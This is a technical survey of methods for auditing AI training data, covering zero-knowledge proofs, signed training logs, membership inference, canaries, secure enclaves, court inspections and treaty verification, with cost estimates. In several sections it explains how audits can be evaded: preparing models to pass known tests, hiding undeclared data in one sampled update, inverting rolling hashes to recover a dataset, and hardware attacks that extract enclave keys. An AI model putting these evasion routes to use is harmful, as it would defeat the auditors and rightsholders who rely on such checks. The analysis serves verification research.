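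The method does not prove which data the developer used, although its name stands for "proof of training". A low loss on a page of a novel might mean that the model trained on that page, on another edition, or on many blog posts that quote it. The signal is clearer for large bodies of text. In one earlier experiment that *zkLLMPoT* cites, further training on biomedical papers cut the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, raising the typical probability of a correct token by about 40%. A single listed document would rarely have so large an effect.

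The developer also sees the auditor's text. A publisher may not mind, but a biosecurity body could not use its secret list this way.

Whether a developer commits to its training data before or after learning the test matters for other certificates too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine schemes for certifying a hidden model's accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable to developers who prepare for the audit. A developer that knows the test beforehand can choose training data that produce a model which passes and then behaves differently. It can do this without breaking the cryptography, even if it trains honestly on the data it committed to. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The paper recommends testing on data that are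 independent of both the model and its training set, which in practice means drawing new data for each audit.

### Keeping a log and checking parts of it

An auditor that is allowed to see the data and the weights can check training without zero-knowledge proofs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a transcript containing the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The auditor picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. It has to allow a small difference, because two runs on real hardware rarely agree exactly.

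Repeating much of the run would be too expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that uses a habit of neural networks. Just after training on an example, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect then fades. For an example d and a saved copy W of the model, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

M should jump between the copy saved just before the model trained on d and the one saved just after. The auditor can also use these jumps to estimate how many of the claimed examples the developer skipped. It finds the jump size that only 10% of unseen examples fall below. Skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If 4% of all the claimed examples do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the claimed examples (4% / 10%).

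Before training, the developer must also fix the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Otherwise it could produce a believable transcript of a run that never took place, either by picking supposedly random initial weights close to the finished model or by inventing data that push the weights to the values it wants.

The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the training run. But Choi and colleagues say that an efficient check is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. The memorisation test can show that the model trained on the declared data, but it can't rule out training on items from a protected list, because the model would memorise the declared data just as well if the developer had mixed in other data.

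### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software designed to catch such additions. The software writes a signed record of every update, including hashes of the data and a short sketch of the weights before and after the update. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so the developer can't later remove or rewrite a record without breaking the chain.

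The sketch makes it practical to record the weights so often. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a few fixed vectors and hashes the results. If four weights are 3, 1, 4 and 2 and the vector is (½, ½, ½, ½), the sketch is 5. Changing any one weight changes the sketch. To keep it at 5, a cheat would have to change at least two weights so that the changes cancel out, or at least eleven with ten suitable vectors. The more weights a cheat has to change, the easier it is to find the changes by checking a few weights at random.

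A sketch can't show whether an update used the declared data, so the software repeats about 1% of the updates from the saved weights and compares the results. It chooses these updates after the record is complete, using a random number computed from the record, so the developer can't know in advance which updates will be checked and run only those honestly.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2 billion, training with it took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. The comparable factor for zero-knowledge proofs is about a thousand. These runs used two processors, so the overhead on a cluster of thousands is less certain.

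They report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model, meaning to plant unwanted behaviour in it. Smaller amounts are another matter. If repeating a false update always exposes it, the chance of catching k of them is

1 − 0.99^k

If a verifier repeats a random 1% of the training updates, its chance of catching at least one false update is over 99% when there are 500 of them and 63% when there are 100, but only 1% when there is one. A large language model can process a million tokens or more in one update, enough for several novels, so a developer that wanted to hide a few books would put them all in the same update and almost certainly go undetected. Even if the verifier repeated 10% of the updates, the developer would escape detection 90% of the time.

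### Searching the log for a passage

To make the log searchable, the software also hashes every run of L consecutive tokens, with L set to 32 in the sample code. If the tokens are numbered d₁, d₂ and so on, the first hash is

H₁ = d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L modulo p

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. With a = 10, p = 97 and runs of three, the tokens 4, 1, 7 and 2 give 417 and 172, which are 29 and 75 modulo 97. A publisher can hash its own novel the same way and look for matches. It doesn't have to show the novel to anyone, so this part would suit a secret list.

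The developer has to disclose much more. To check that a given text is absent, the verifier must compute a sketch of the finished weights and find it in the log, so the developer must release at least those weights. To have its declared training data certified as well, the developer must disclose the data and the training procedure. Neither check works for a model available only through an online service, which is how many of the most capable models are sold.

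The hashes also reveal more than Liu and Sharma's description of the system as "privacy-preserving" suggests. They use no secret key, so anyone who has them can check any text against them. The project's public leaderboard is designed to compare the hashes with known collections and show which ones match and how much of the text they account for. A competitor could do the same with its own collections.

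Someone who receives the hashes in order may even be able to recover text that nobody else has. Neighbouring runs differ only in the token that drops out and the one that comes in, so the others cancel:

H₂ − aH₁ = d_(L+1) − a^L d₁ modulo p

In the example, both sides are 76. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion pairs of tokens. If p has about 60 bits, usually only one of those pairs fits, and a computer can find it by trying 100,000 values for d₁. Repeating this along the log would reveal nearly the whole dataset. The leaderboard's database puts the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can show whether a hash is probably present but doesn't keep the order. The filter helps only if outsiders can't get the original log. A keyed hash from an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) would be safer, but the developer would have to query a key server for every run of tokens.

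### Who guards the log

The recording software runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer may tamper with anything else there. They therefore put the signing keys in a deliberately scrambled program, which they assume the developer can't imitate, copy or alter. Their mathematical guarantees depend on this assumption. Replacing the scrambled program with a zero-knowledge proof would remove that dependence but would be slower.

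Scrambling of this sort has a poor record. Within a few years of its publication, cryptographers broke the first version of the standard cipher AES that was designed to hide its key this way. Scrambling may be good enough for a leaderboard of academic models, where cheating gains little. A company facing a large copyright claim would have more to gain from breaking the program, and it would have skilled engineers to do it. Secure enclaves, discussed in the next section, would move the keys into hardware.

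*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes relying on outside monitoring instead. The developer would commit to its data, initial weights and training procedure, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. The auditor's devices would record hashes of the traffic between the developer's machines. The auditor would later pick training steps at random, and the developer would prove in zero knowledge that those steps fit both sets of hashes.

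Unlike Training Witnesses, this would keep the weights, the data and even the model's architecture secret. The developer could also prove that a public classifier flags no more than an agreed share of the dataset, as estimated from a random sample. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model with 405 billion parameters would cost 2 to 10% more, mostly because the processors would have to give exactly the same result every time.

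Nobody has built the system yet. The paper estimates that a proof of concept would take about three years, and it lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates the corrections to the weights, for a model of at least a million parameters. The paper says nobody has demonstrated one. This presumably refers to proofs with the floating-point arithmetic that processors use, because Kaizen handles ten million parameters with simpler numbers. Many leading models use both reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model's weights for each token, but the system doesn't yet cover either.

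Random sampling has the same weakness here as in Training Witnesses. Swapping one document changes nearly every correction in the step that uses it, so an auditor who checked that step would probably notice. But the auditor would have to pick that step out of perhaps a million.

### Looking for traces in the model

A novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book can usually examine only the model, without a proof or log. Membership inference means trying to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differ between inputs it has trained on and inputs it hasn't. They showed that this could work on models trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and on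 hospital discharge records. For language models, a simple version is to check whether the loss on a passage is suspiciously low.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can say how low a model's loss on a text must be to be suspicious. To convince a court that a model was trained on her book, a novelist would have to show that a membership inference test rarely gives a positive result for a model that wasn't. Measuring this false-positive rate would require many models trained in the same way without the book. She doesn't know what else was in the training set, and retraining a large model even once costs far too much.

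She might instead compare her book with novels published after the model was trained. Even if the model predicts hers better than 99 of 100 newer ones, that does not establish a false-positive rate of 1%, because the model may have read reviews, summaries and quotations of her book, while none yet existed for the newer novels.

Membership inference tests also often flag items that resemble training examples but were not in the training set, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them were in its training set. In their example, an investigator presents a match in court, and the accused company discredits it by showing how often the test fails on similar items.

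A company accused of training on certain data might also offer a training log in its defense. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines whether a model's owner can rebut such an accusation. A log made after training is weak evidence. Choi and colleagues cite researchers who forged training transcripts for small networks to support false claims about the data, and say that fixing the order of the data before training would have prevented the forgery.

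### Planting evidence in advance

Rightsholders can get a reliable false-positive rate if they prepare before anyone scrapes their work. A publisher could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, hide one chosen at random in a web page and keep the other 999 private. If a model never trained on the page, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it predicts the published string better than all the others. The publisher doesn't need to retrain a model to find this rate, because it chose the string at random.

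Zhang and colleagues recommend such planted strings, known as canaries, along with two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can watermark its text, for example by choosing at random between synonyms throughout a book, and then test whether the model prefers the published choices. It can also get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Many online services don't reveal the probabilities that a canary test needs. A developer could supply those probabilities along with a proof like *zkLLMPoT*'s, which would also show that the developer had not switched to another model for the test. At the published speeds, proving the loss on 1,000 separate strings would take 11 to 16 hours for a model of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and less if each string were much shorter than 512 tokens.

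Canaries help only with text that people publish after deciding to protect it. Nobody can add one to abuse images that already circulate or to the genome of a known virus. A developer may also remove canary strings when it cleans its data, either on purpose or because random characters look like junk, so a model that shows no sign of the canary may still have trained on the rest of the page.

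## Audits through reviewed code and secure enclaves

An audit needs much less computation if a person or machine can compare the protected list and the dataset in readable form. A developer can run an auditor's search on its own computers, both sides can load their data into a secure enclave, or an outside inspector can examine the data in person. These methods replace some of the cryptography with trust in a company, a chip or an inspector.

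### Searches that the developer runs

In 2024 the non-profits OpenMined and EleutherAI tested a way for outsiders to search private training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* (Bejan and Huebner, 2024) describes the test. EleutherAI, which trains open language models, acted as the developer. OpenMined supplied PySyft, software that lets outsiders submit programs to run on data they can't read.

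EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, most of them unfiltered web pages. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body, contributed a non-public collection with many documents about the organisms the evaluator would look for. These organisms were *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless to most adults. All three are common in research and stood in for more dangerous ones.

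The search had five steps:

1. EleutherAI gave the evaluator mock data, which had the same structure as the real documents but invented contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI read the program and approved it. It could also have asked for changes.
4. The program ran on the real documents, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator.

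The program ranked documents with TF-IDF, a standard method that gives more weight to rare words. If N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain a word, the word's weight in one document is

(times the word occurs in the document) × log(N / n)

Suppose 20 of 200,000 documents contain "subtilis". The base-10 logarithm of 200,000/20 is 4, so a document that uses the word three times scores 3 × 4 = 12. A word that occurs in every document scores 0, because log(1) is 0.

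In the table of results, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Organism searched for | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus subtilis* (as "subtilis") | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| Influenza virus (as "influenza") | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus (as "RSV") | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |

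OpenMined reports that the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents. But 0.03% of 200,000 is already 60, so this figure probably refers to a single search. If the RSV search returned 60 documents, only six or seven of them were relevant, and the search missed another four or five relevant ones.

"Subtilis" probably worked best because people write it in fewer ways. Many of the documents the searches missed were about products and reagents. The low precision may partly come from the scoring, which treated only documents already known to be dangerous as correct. An ordinary web page about the flu season would presumably have counted as a mistake.

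The organisers could calculate these figures only because they knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before they submit it.

This method is cheap, and the evaluator can run almost any analysis that the developer will approve. But EleutherAI saw the search terms. This was harmless because they were the names of three well-known organisms, but a biosecurity body could not submit a secret list of dangerous mutations this way. The evaluator also had no proof that the program had run on the promised documents. A developer with something to hide could run it on a copy with the incriminating documents removed, or refuse to approve an analysis that might expose it.

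### How an enclave compares two secrets

Whoever runs a server can normally read everything in its memory. A secure enclave prevents this by encrypting its memory with a key that the chip creates at start-up and that no software can read. The chip also has a signing key, derived from secrets the manufacturer put into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' signing keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

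The chip uses its signing key for attestation, which means reporting what software the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations can use this to protect their data from each other. For a hotline's list and a developer's dataset, it would work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on an open-source comparison program. Each builds it from the source code and calculates its hash.
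2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the comparison program.
3. The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the public key and a random number chosen by the side requesting the report.
4. Each side checks the signature, the random number and the hashes. The random number shows that the report is new.
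5. Each side encrypts its data so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and sends them.
6. The program compares the data, sends out the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The side that rents the machine can switch it off but can't read the other side's data. To get at the data, the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together, unless someone found a flaw in the hardware or the software.

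The program inside the enclave compares the data using ordinary computation, so it can match perceptual hashes at any threshold, which fuzzy private set intersection (PSI) can't yet do for large image collections. It can also compute the fingerprints directly from the developer's files, which prevents the developer from entering invented ones. And it can check that the files match a commitment the developer published earlier.

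Both sides have to be able to inspect the program, because a program that copied the list to the developer would still get a valid signature. This is difficult if part of the code is a trade secret, such as a proprietary perceptual hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting the owner hide that part as long as the enclave restricts it to an agreed set of functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

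### Audits of secret models

So far, organisations have mostly tried enclave audits with secret test questions and secret models, not with protected lists and datasets. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AISI and OpenMined. The participants used GPT-2, a small public language model from 2019, and five rows of public biology questions as stand-ins for the secret model and questions. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that time.

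*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger model, with eight billion parameters, in an enclave that had no graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor. The model had to run at reduced precision to fit in memory, and its accuracy on one test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% at higher precision.

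Their design publishes the result together with hashes of the model and the test. A second enclave can later prove to users that their answers come from the audited model, so a company can't have one model audited and offer another to its customers.

Newer Nvidia graphics processors have enclaves, which the company says slow them by less than 5%. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test on one of these processors in August 2026. This time both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft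 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to run code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly and compare its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. The evaluators were better protected than if they had simply sent Google their prompts, but they still had to trust Google a good deal.

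A list holder could use the same arrangement to look for signs that a model was trained on its list. In an enclave, a biosecurity body could measure the model's loss on secret passages without showing them to anyone, whereas with *zkLLMPoT* the developer sees the passages on which it proves the loss. A low loss would not prove that the model was trained on those passages.

### Checking datasets and training in an enclave

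A training dataset is often too large for an enclave's memory, so the enclave has to read it from an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could replace records between the check and the training. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the enclave hash each record as it reads it and multiply the hashes together modulo a large prime. The product is the same in any order, so training software can still read the records in random order, as it usually does.

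For example, if three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, their product modulo 23 is 13 in any order. If someone replaces the last record with one whose hash is 8, the product becomes 5. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the owner can't return a record other than the one the software requested without changing the product.

When training ends, the chip signs a report that links the dataset's hash to the training settings and the finished weights. If the dataset had already passed a check against a protected list, this report and the one from that check would together be evidence that the model was trained on the checked data. An enclave could also protect the signing keys that Liu and Sharma keep in a scrambled program.

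The overhead of hashing depends on how much other work the computer does for each record. Training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters took 425 minutes when the enclave read the records from disk, 6% longer than the 401 minutes it took without hashing. Calculating statistics about a dataset of 74 million records took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer, because hashing a record took about two-thirds as long as analysing it. When the dataset fitted in memory, the overhead was about 0.02%. A check against a protected list does little work per record, so its overhead would probably be closer to 74% than to 6%.

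These tests used a single graphics processor. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, so the method can't yet cover the largest models.

### Comparing texts by meaning

Enclaves are fast enough to run language models, which can recognise paraphrases that share no exact sequence of words. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) gave a model in an enclave several private sets of encyclopedia summaries and asked which categories the sets had in common. With privacy protections in place, three models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

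Encrypting memory doesn't stop a model from repeating private text in its answers, so Duddu and He added two protections. They retrained the models to resist hostile queries, and they used another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Together, these reduced the share of answers that revealed private items under hostile queries from between 49 and 100% to between 2 and 4%. A publisher comparing its catalogue with a dataset might accept that rate, but it is far too high for a list of biological hazards.

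The machine's owner may also be able to see which parts of memory a program reads, even if the contents are encrypted. In a search for relevant documents, an observer who guessed among the records the program had read was right 63% of the time. Duddu and He reduced this to 5% by making the model read every record for every query. Each record takes the model two or three seconds, so they consider the method impractical for more than 100,000 records.

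Reading everything is much more practical for simple fingerprints. Duddu and He adapted this method from Carousel, an earlier system that handles about 3,700 lookups a second in a table of 67 million entries. At that rate, one machine could check 5.5 billion files in about 17 days without revealing which entries it looked up.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks on enclaves, *TEE.fail* and Battering RAM. Both require attaching a small device to the server's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces them to a common weakness. Current server enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, so repeated values produce a recognisable pattern. Fixing this would require changing the processors.

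SC Media reports that TEE.fail used cheap electronics to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, and that neither company plans to issue a fix. The keys can include those that sign attestation reports, and TEE.fail showed that the attack could also undermine Nvidia's enclaves. An attacker with a signing key could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. A hotline that trusted the machine's report would then send its list to a machine the attacker could read.

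A developer's own building is a poor place for the enclave, because the developer has physical access and may have a reason to cheat. Guarded cloud data centres are safer, according to *TEE Anchor*, but a company that audits its own model in its own cloud loses some of that advantage. Many published designs don't address physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for instance, exclude them from their guarantees.

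Running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers would make the result harder to fake. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, it would also give an attacker more chances to steal the secrets, since breaking any one enclave would be enough. A hotline could limit the damage by loading values masked with an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) and keeping the key elsewhere, but the check would then find only exact matches.

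### Inspection under a court order

In some copyright cases, plaintiffs have been able to inspect an AI company's training data directly. Authors including Sarah Silverman, Paul Tremblay and Ta-Nehisi Coates sued OpenAI in California. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted an inspection procedure both sides had agreed on. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view its training data.

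The authors' representatives had to go to a secure room at OpenAI's office in San Francisco and use a computer with no internet or other network access. TechStory lists further conditions. Everyone had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave phones, cameras and computers outside. They could type notes on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy training data into them. At the end of each day, OpenAI's staff supervised the transfer of the notes to another device.

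Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a later order to produce training data. The court agreed to keep the size and technical details of one OpenAI dataset out of the public record and told the two sides to file an updated security plan, again under seal.

Courts can also have the developer run the search, much as EleutherAI did. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the procedure requires OpenAI to take two samples of five million rows each from its records of ChatGPT conversations, do its best to anonymise them, and run keyword searches. These records aren't training data, but a court could order similar searches of a training set. If the samples were random, text that occurred in one row in a million would turn up in about five rows of each sample. Such a search could show how common copied news articles are, but it would probably miss any particular novel.

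A court can order a company to produce its data and punish it for holding some back, which neither a PSI protocol nor an enclave can do. It can also let people examine what surrounds a match, which may help show where the company got a book. But someone has to sue first, which is slow and expensive, and other authors can't use the findings when they stay under seal.

### A permanent inspector

A permanent inspector could carry out such checks without a lawsuit. Hotlines, publishers and biosecurity bodies would give it their lists, and developers would give it access to their datasets. It would compare the lists with the datasets, report the agreed result and delete its copies. In the Gemini test, AVERI did part of this job by handling MLCommons's prompts and judging the model's responses.

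The inspector would need a contract or a legal right to examine the developer's storage and training records, because otherwise the developer could choose what to show it. It would also need staff who understood how companies assemble training data. To review matches with abuse images, it would need legal permission to handle the images, or it would have to leave that work to a body such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

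A human inspector could resolve disputed face matches, which requires someone to see both pictures, and could ask engineers why a disk was missing from the inventory. However, an inspection organisation that held many secret lists and had access to several companies' datasets would be an obvious target for hackers. It could reduce the risk by working on a guarded site, keeping each list in an enclave and never taking a developer's data away. It would also need income that did not depend on pleasing the companies it inspected.

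### Proposals for regular audits

OpenMined and its partners want to extend double-blind tests to larger models. Pour Demain, a think tank, proposes letting auditors examine a model's internal workings inside an enclave. Other publications, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), propose inspections to verify agreements between countries.

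| Method | Main proponents | Who would hold the protected list | Tests by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches run by the developer | OpenMined | the auditor, but the developer sees the search terms | 200,000 documents with harmless organisms |
| Double-blind enclave audits | OpenMined, Google DeepMind, AVERI | the list holder or an auditor it trusts | secret prompts with a commercial model |
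| Enclave access to a model's internals | Pour Demain | the auditor | a technical demonstration |
| International inspections | Scher and Thiergart, among others | undecided, perhaps an international agency | proposals only |

Double-blind audits have made the most progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) judged that they needed large efficiency gains before they could work for the most advanced models. The Gemini test later that year showed that they could work for a commercial model, but it used one graphics processor, while the largest models need many working together. Trask, Messing and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time. Auditors might reduce that work by reusing the same approved program, which would be easier for comparing fingerprints than for testing a model's behaviour.

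In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or tests confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards.

Under Pour Demain's plan, auditors could record and alter a model's internal activity, which may reveal things that its answers do not. But the more an auditor can extract from a model, the harder it is for the developer to be sure that its secrets aren't leaking. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts software in enclaves, reports an overhead of 33 to 38% for a demonstration on its system.

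Some audits don't need an enclave. xD's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing* demonstrates a cryptographic method for measuring how well a model works for different groups of people. One party has the model and another has sensitive personal data. Because the audit needs only totals, they can calculate the results for each group without revealing individual records.

### Verifying international agreements

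Countries that agreed to limit AI development would want evidence that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart find that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds security cameras, satellite images and information from companies that supply data centres. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

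Inspectors can miss training that a developer spreads over many small sites. Companies may also object to inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. It therefore recommends inspecting only the largest groups of computers. That may be enough for an agreement about very large training runs, but not for a ban on certain data, because a developer could fine-tune an existing model on forbidden data with a much smaller machine.

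An agreement on training data would also need a list that rival governments trusted. A government might refuse to give its list of biological hazards to another country's inspectors, and that country might suspect that the list included things other than biological hazards. Enclaves or PSI could let each government use its own list without showing it to the others, but every country would then have to trust the same chips or cryptography.

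*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to detect undeclared training. Chips would produce signed receipts for the work they did, and the developer would show that the receipts accounted for the full capacity of its data centres, which would mean no computing time was left there for secret training.

The accounts would have to be very precise to rule out training on a small amount of forbidden data. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days. If the receipts cover 99% of that, 10,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, which could be enough to adapt a large model to thousands of books. The developer might also have rented computers elsewhere.

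## The cost of checking a web-scale corpus

Checking a whole training set against a protected list could cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to more than half a billion dollars. The price depends mostly on whether the check looks for exact copies and on how much the developer has to prove.

The totals below are rough estimates, not published results. In the image example, a developer checks 5.5 billion images, the size of the cleaned LAION-5B, against the IWF's list of 3.2 million fingerprints. In the text example, a developer checks a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens, as many as Reflection AI used for its Beam model in 2026, against a publisher's list of 1,000 novels with 100,000 tokens each. Cutting both into 13-token sequences gives about 23.8 trillion sequences for the developer and 100 million for the publisher.

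Waiwitlikhit and colleagues paid $1.286 an hour for a cloud machine with 32 processor threads and a graphics processor. They estimated that sending 5 petabytes out of the cloud would cost $450,000, or 9 cents per gigabyte. The estimates leave out staff, storage and legal work.

| Method | 5.5 billion images | 23.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash matching | $200 | $35 |
| Exact private set intersection (PSI) | $210 to $290 | $35,000 to $390,000 |
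| Similarity matching by three parties | $83,000 | $84,000 |
| Secure enclave | $1,800 | $75, or $2.3 million if it hides its lookups |
| Zero-knowledge proof, exact matches | $600 | $1.7 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof, using a neural network | $550 million | $680 million |

### Exact matches

If the images average 100 kB, they take up 550 terabytes. A machine that reads a gigabyte a second can hash them all in 153 hours, which costs about $200. Looking up the hashes takes minutes more. At four bytes per token, the text takes up about 95 terabytes, so reading it costs about $35, and the machine can hash and look up the sequences as it reads.

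PSI adds little to the time needed to check images. In *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-sized Sets*, Badrinarayanan, Kumaresan and colleagues matched two sets of a billion items in 83 minutes, with six servers on each side. An earlier run of the same size on two servers took 34.2 hours.

They did this by splitting the work. Each side hashes its items, sorts the hashes into 2,048 bins and adds dummy items until all the bins are the same size. The servers then run an ordinary PSI protocol on each pair of bins, many at a time. Hashing first spreads the items evenly across the bins. If the parties sorted the unhashed items instead, say alphabetically, the bin sizes would reveal how each side's items were distributed. More bins help only up to a point, because scheduling and padding also take time. The run took 154 minutes with 64 bins and 95 minutes with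 8,192.

With 100 million items on each side, the servers exchanged 12.1 GB. The private match was at most 77% slower than an unprotected one between the same two clusters. Scaled up to 5.5 billion items, the run would take 7.6 hours and transfer about 670 GB, costing roughly $30 for machine time and $60 for traffic.

That figure is too high for this example because it assumes a list as long as the dataset. With protection against malicious parties, the newer protocol by Ling and colleagues compared 67 million items with 65,536 in 5.79 seconds on a laptop and sent about 1.1 GB. Splitting the images and the IWF's list into 83 bins would give 83 runs of about that size. Together they would take eight minutes on a fast local network, or about two hours at 100 Mbit/s, and the traffic would cost $8.

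The text corpus has more than 4,000 times as many items, so the same protocol would send about 380 terabytes and cost about $35,000, nearly all of it for traffic. The two sides could cut the cost to a few hundred dollars by keeping only sequences whose hash ends in two zeros, about one in 100. Because they apply the same rule, they both keep or both drop any sequence they share. A copied passage of 1,000 tokens has 988 sequences, and the chance of dropping them all, and so missing the passage, is about one in 20,000. For a passage of 112 tokens, the chance is 37%.

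### Similar items

Nobody can yet meaningfully estimate the resources fuzzy PSI would need for a whole image set. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* tested at most 65,536 items per side, and the image set here is about 84,000 times larger. Its protocol also relies on a spacing between items that large collections of image fingerprints don't have.

The parties could instead compare every image with every list entry, as the three-party system does for iris codes. That would take 17.7 quadrillion comparisons. At that system's speed, 24 graphics processors would need 48 days. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, this would cost about $83,000, not counting traffic between the parties. The actual cost could be much lower, because a PDQ fingerprint is 50 times shorter than an iris code.

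To detect paraphrased text, the developer could cut the corpus into 500-token passages and compute an embedding for each. If two embeddings took as long to compare as two iris codes, comparing the corpus's 47.6 billion passages with the novels' 200,000 would take the same system about 26 days and cost $44,000. Computing the embeddings would add around $40,000, assuming a network with 100 million parameters and a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second.

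An enclave is much cheaper because it works on readable fingerprints. Suppose each processor thread can compute 100 perceptual hashes or compare a billion pairs of them each second. One 32-thread machine could check all the images in 26 days for about $800. In the *Attestable Audits* test, an enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, which would bring the total to $1,800. The program compares each image with the entire list, so an observer can't learn much from which entries it reads.

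That approach would take too long for text, so the enclave would have to look up each sequence in an index. This would cost about $75 if the machine's owner is allowed to see which parts of the index the program reads. If the lookups must be hidden, one machine working at Carousel's rate of 3,700 lookups a second would take 204 years and cost $2.3 million. Processing the lookups in large batches would probably reduce this considerably.

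### Zero-knowledge proofs

A copyright audit like ZkAudit's would cost $550 million for 5.5 billion images, at ten cents an image. The developer would need about 49,000 machines for a year. ZkAudit's training proofs are 9 kB each and take 10 milliseconds to check. One such proof per image would fill 50 terabytes and take a single thread 1.7 years to check.

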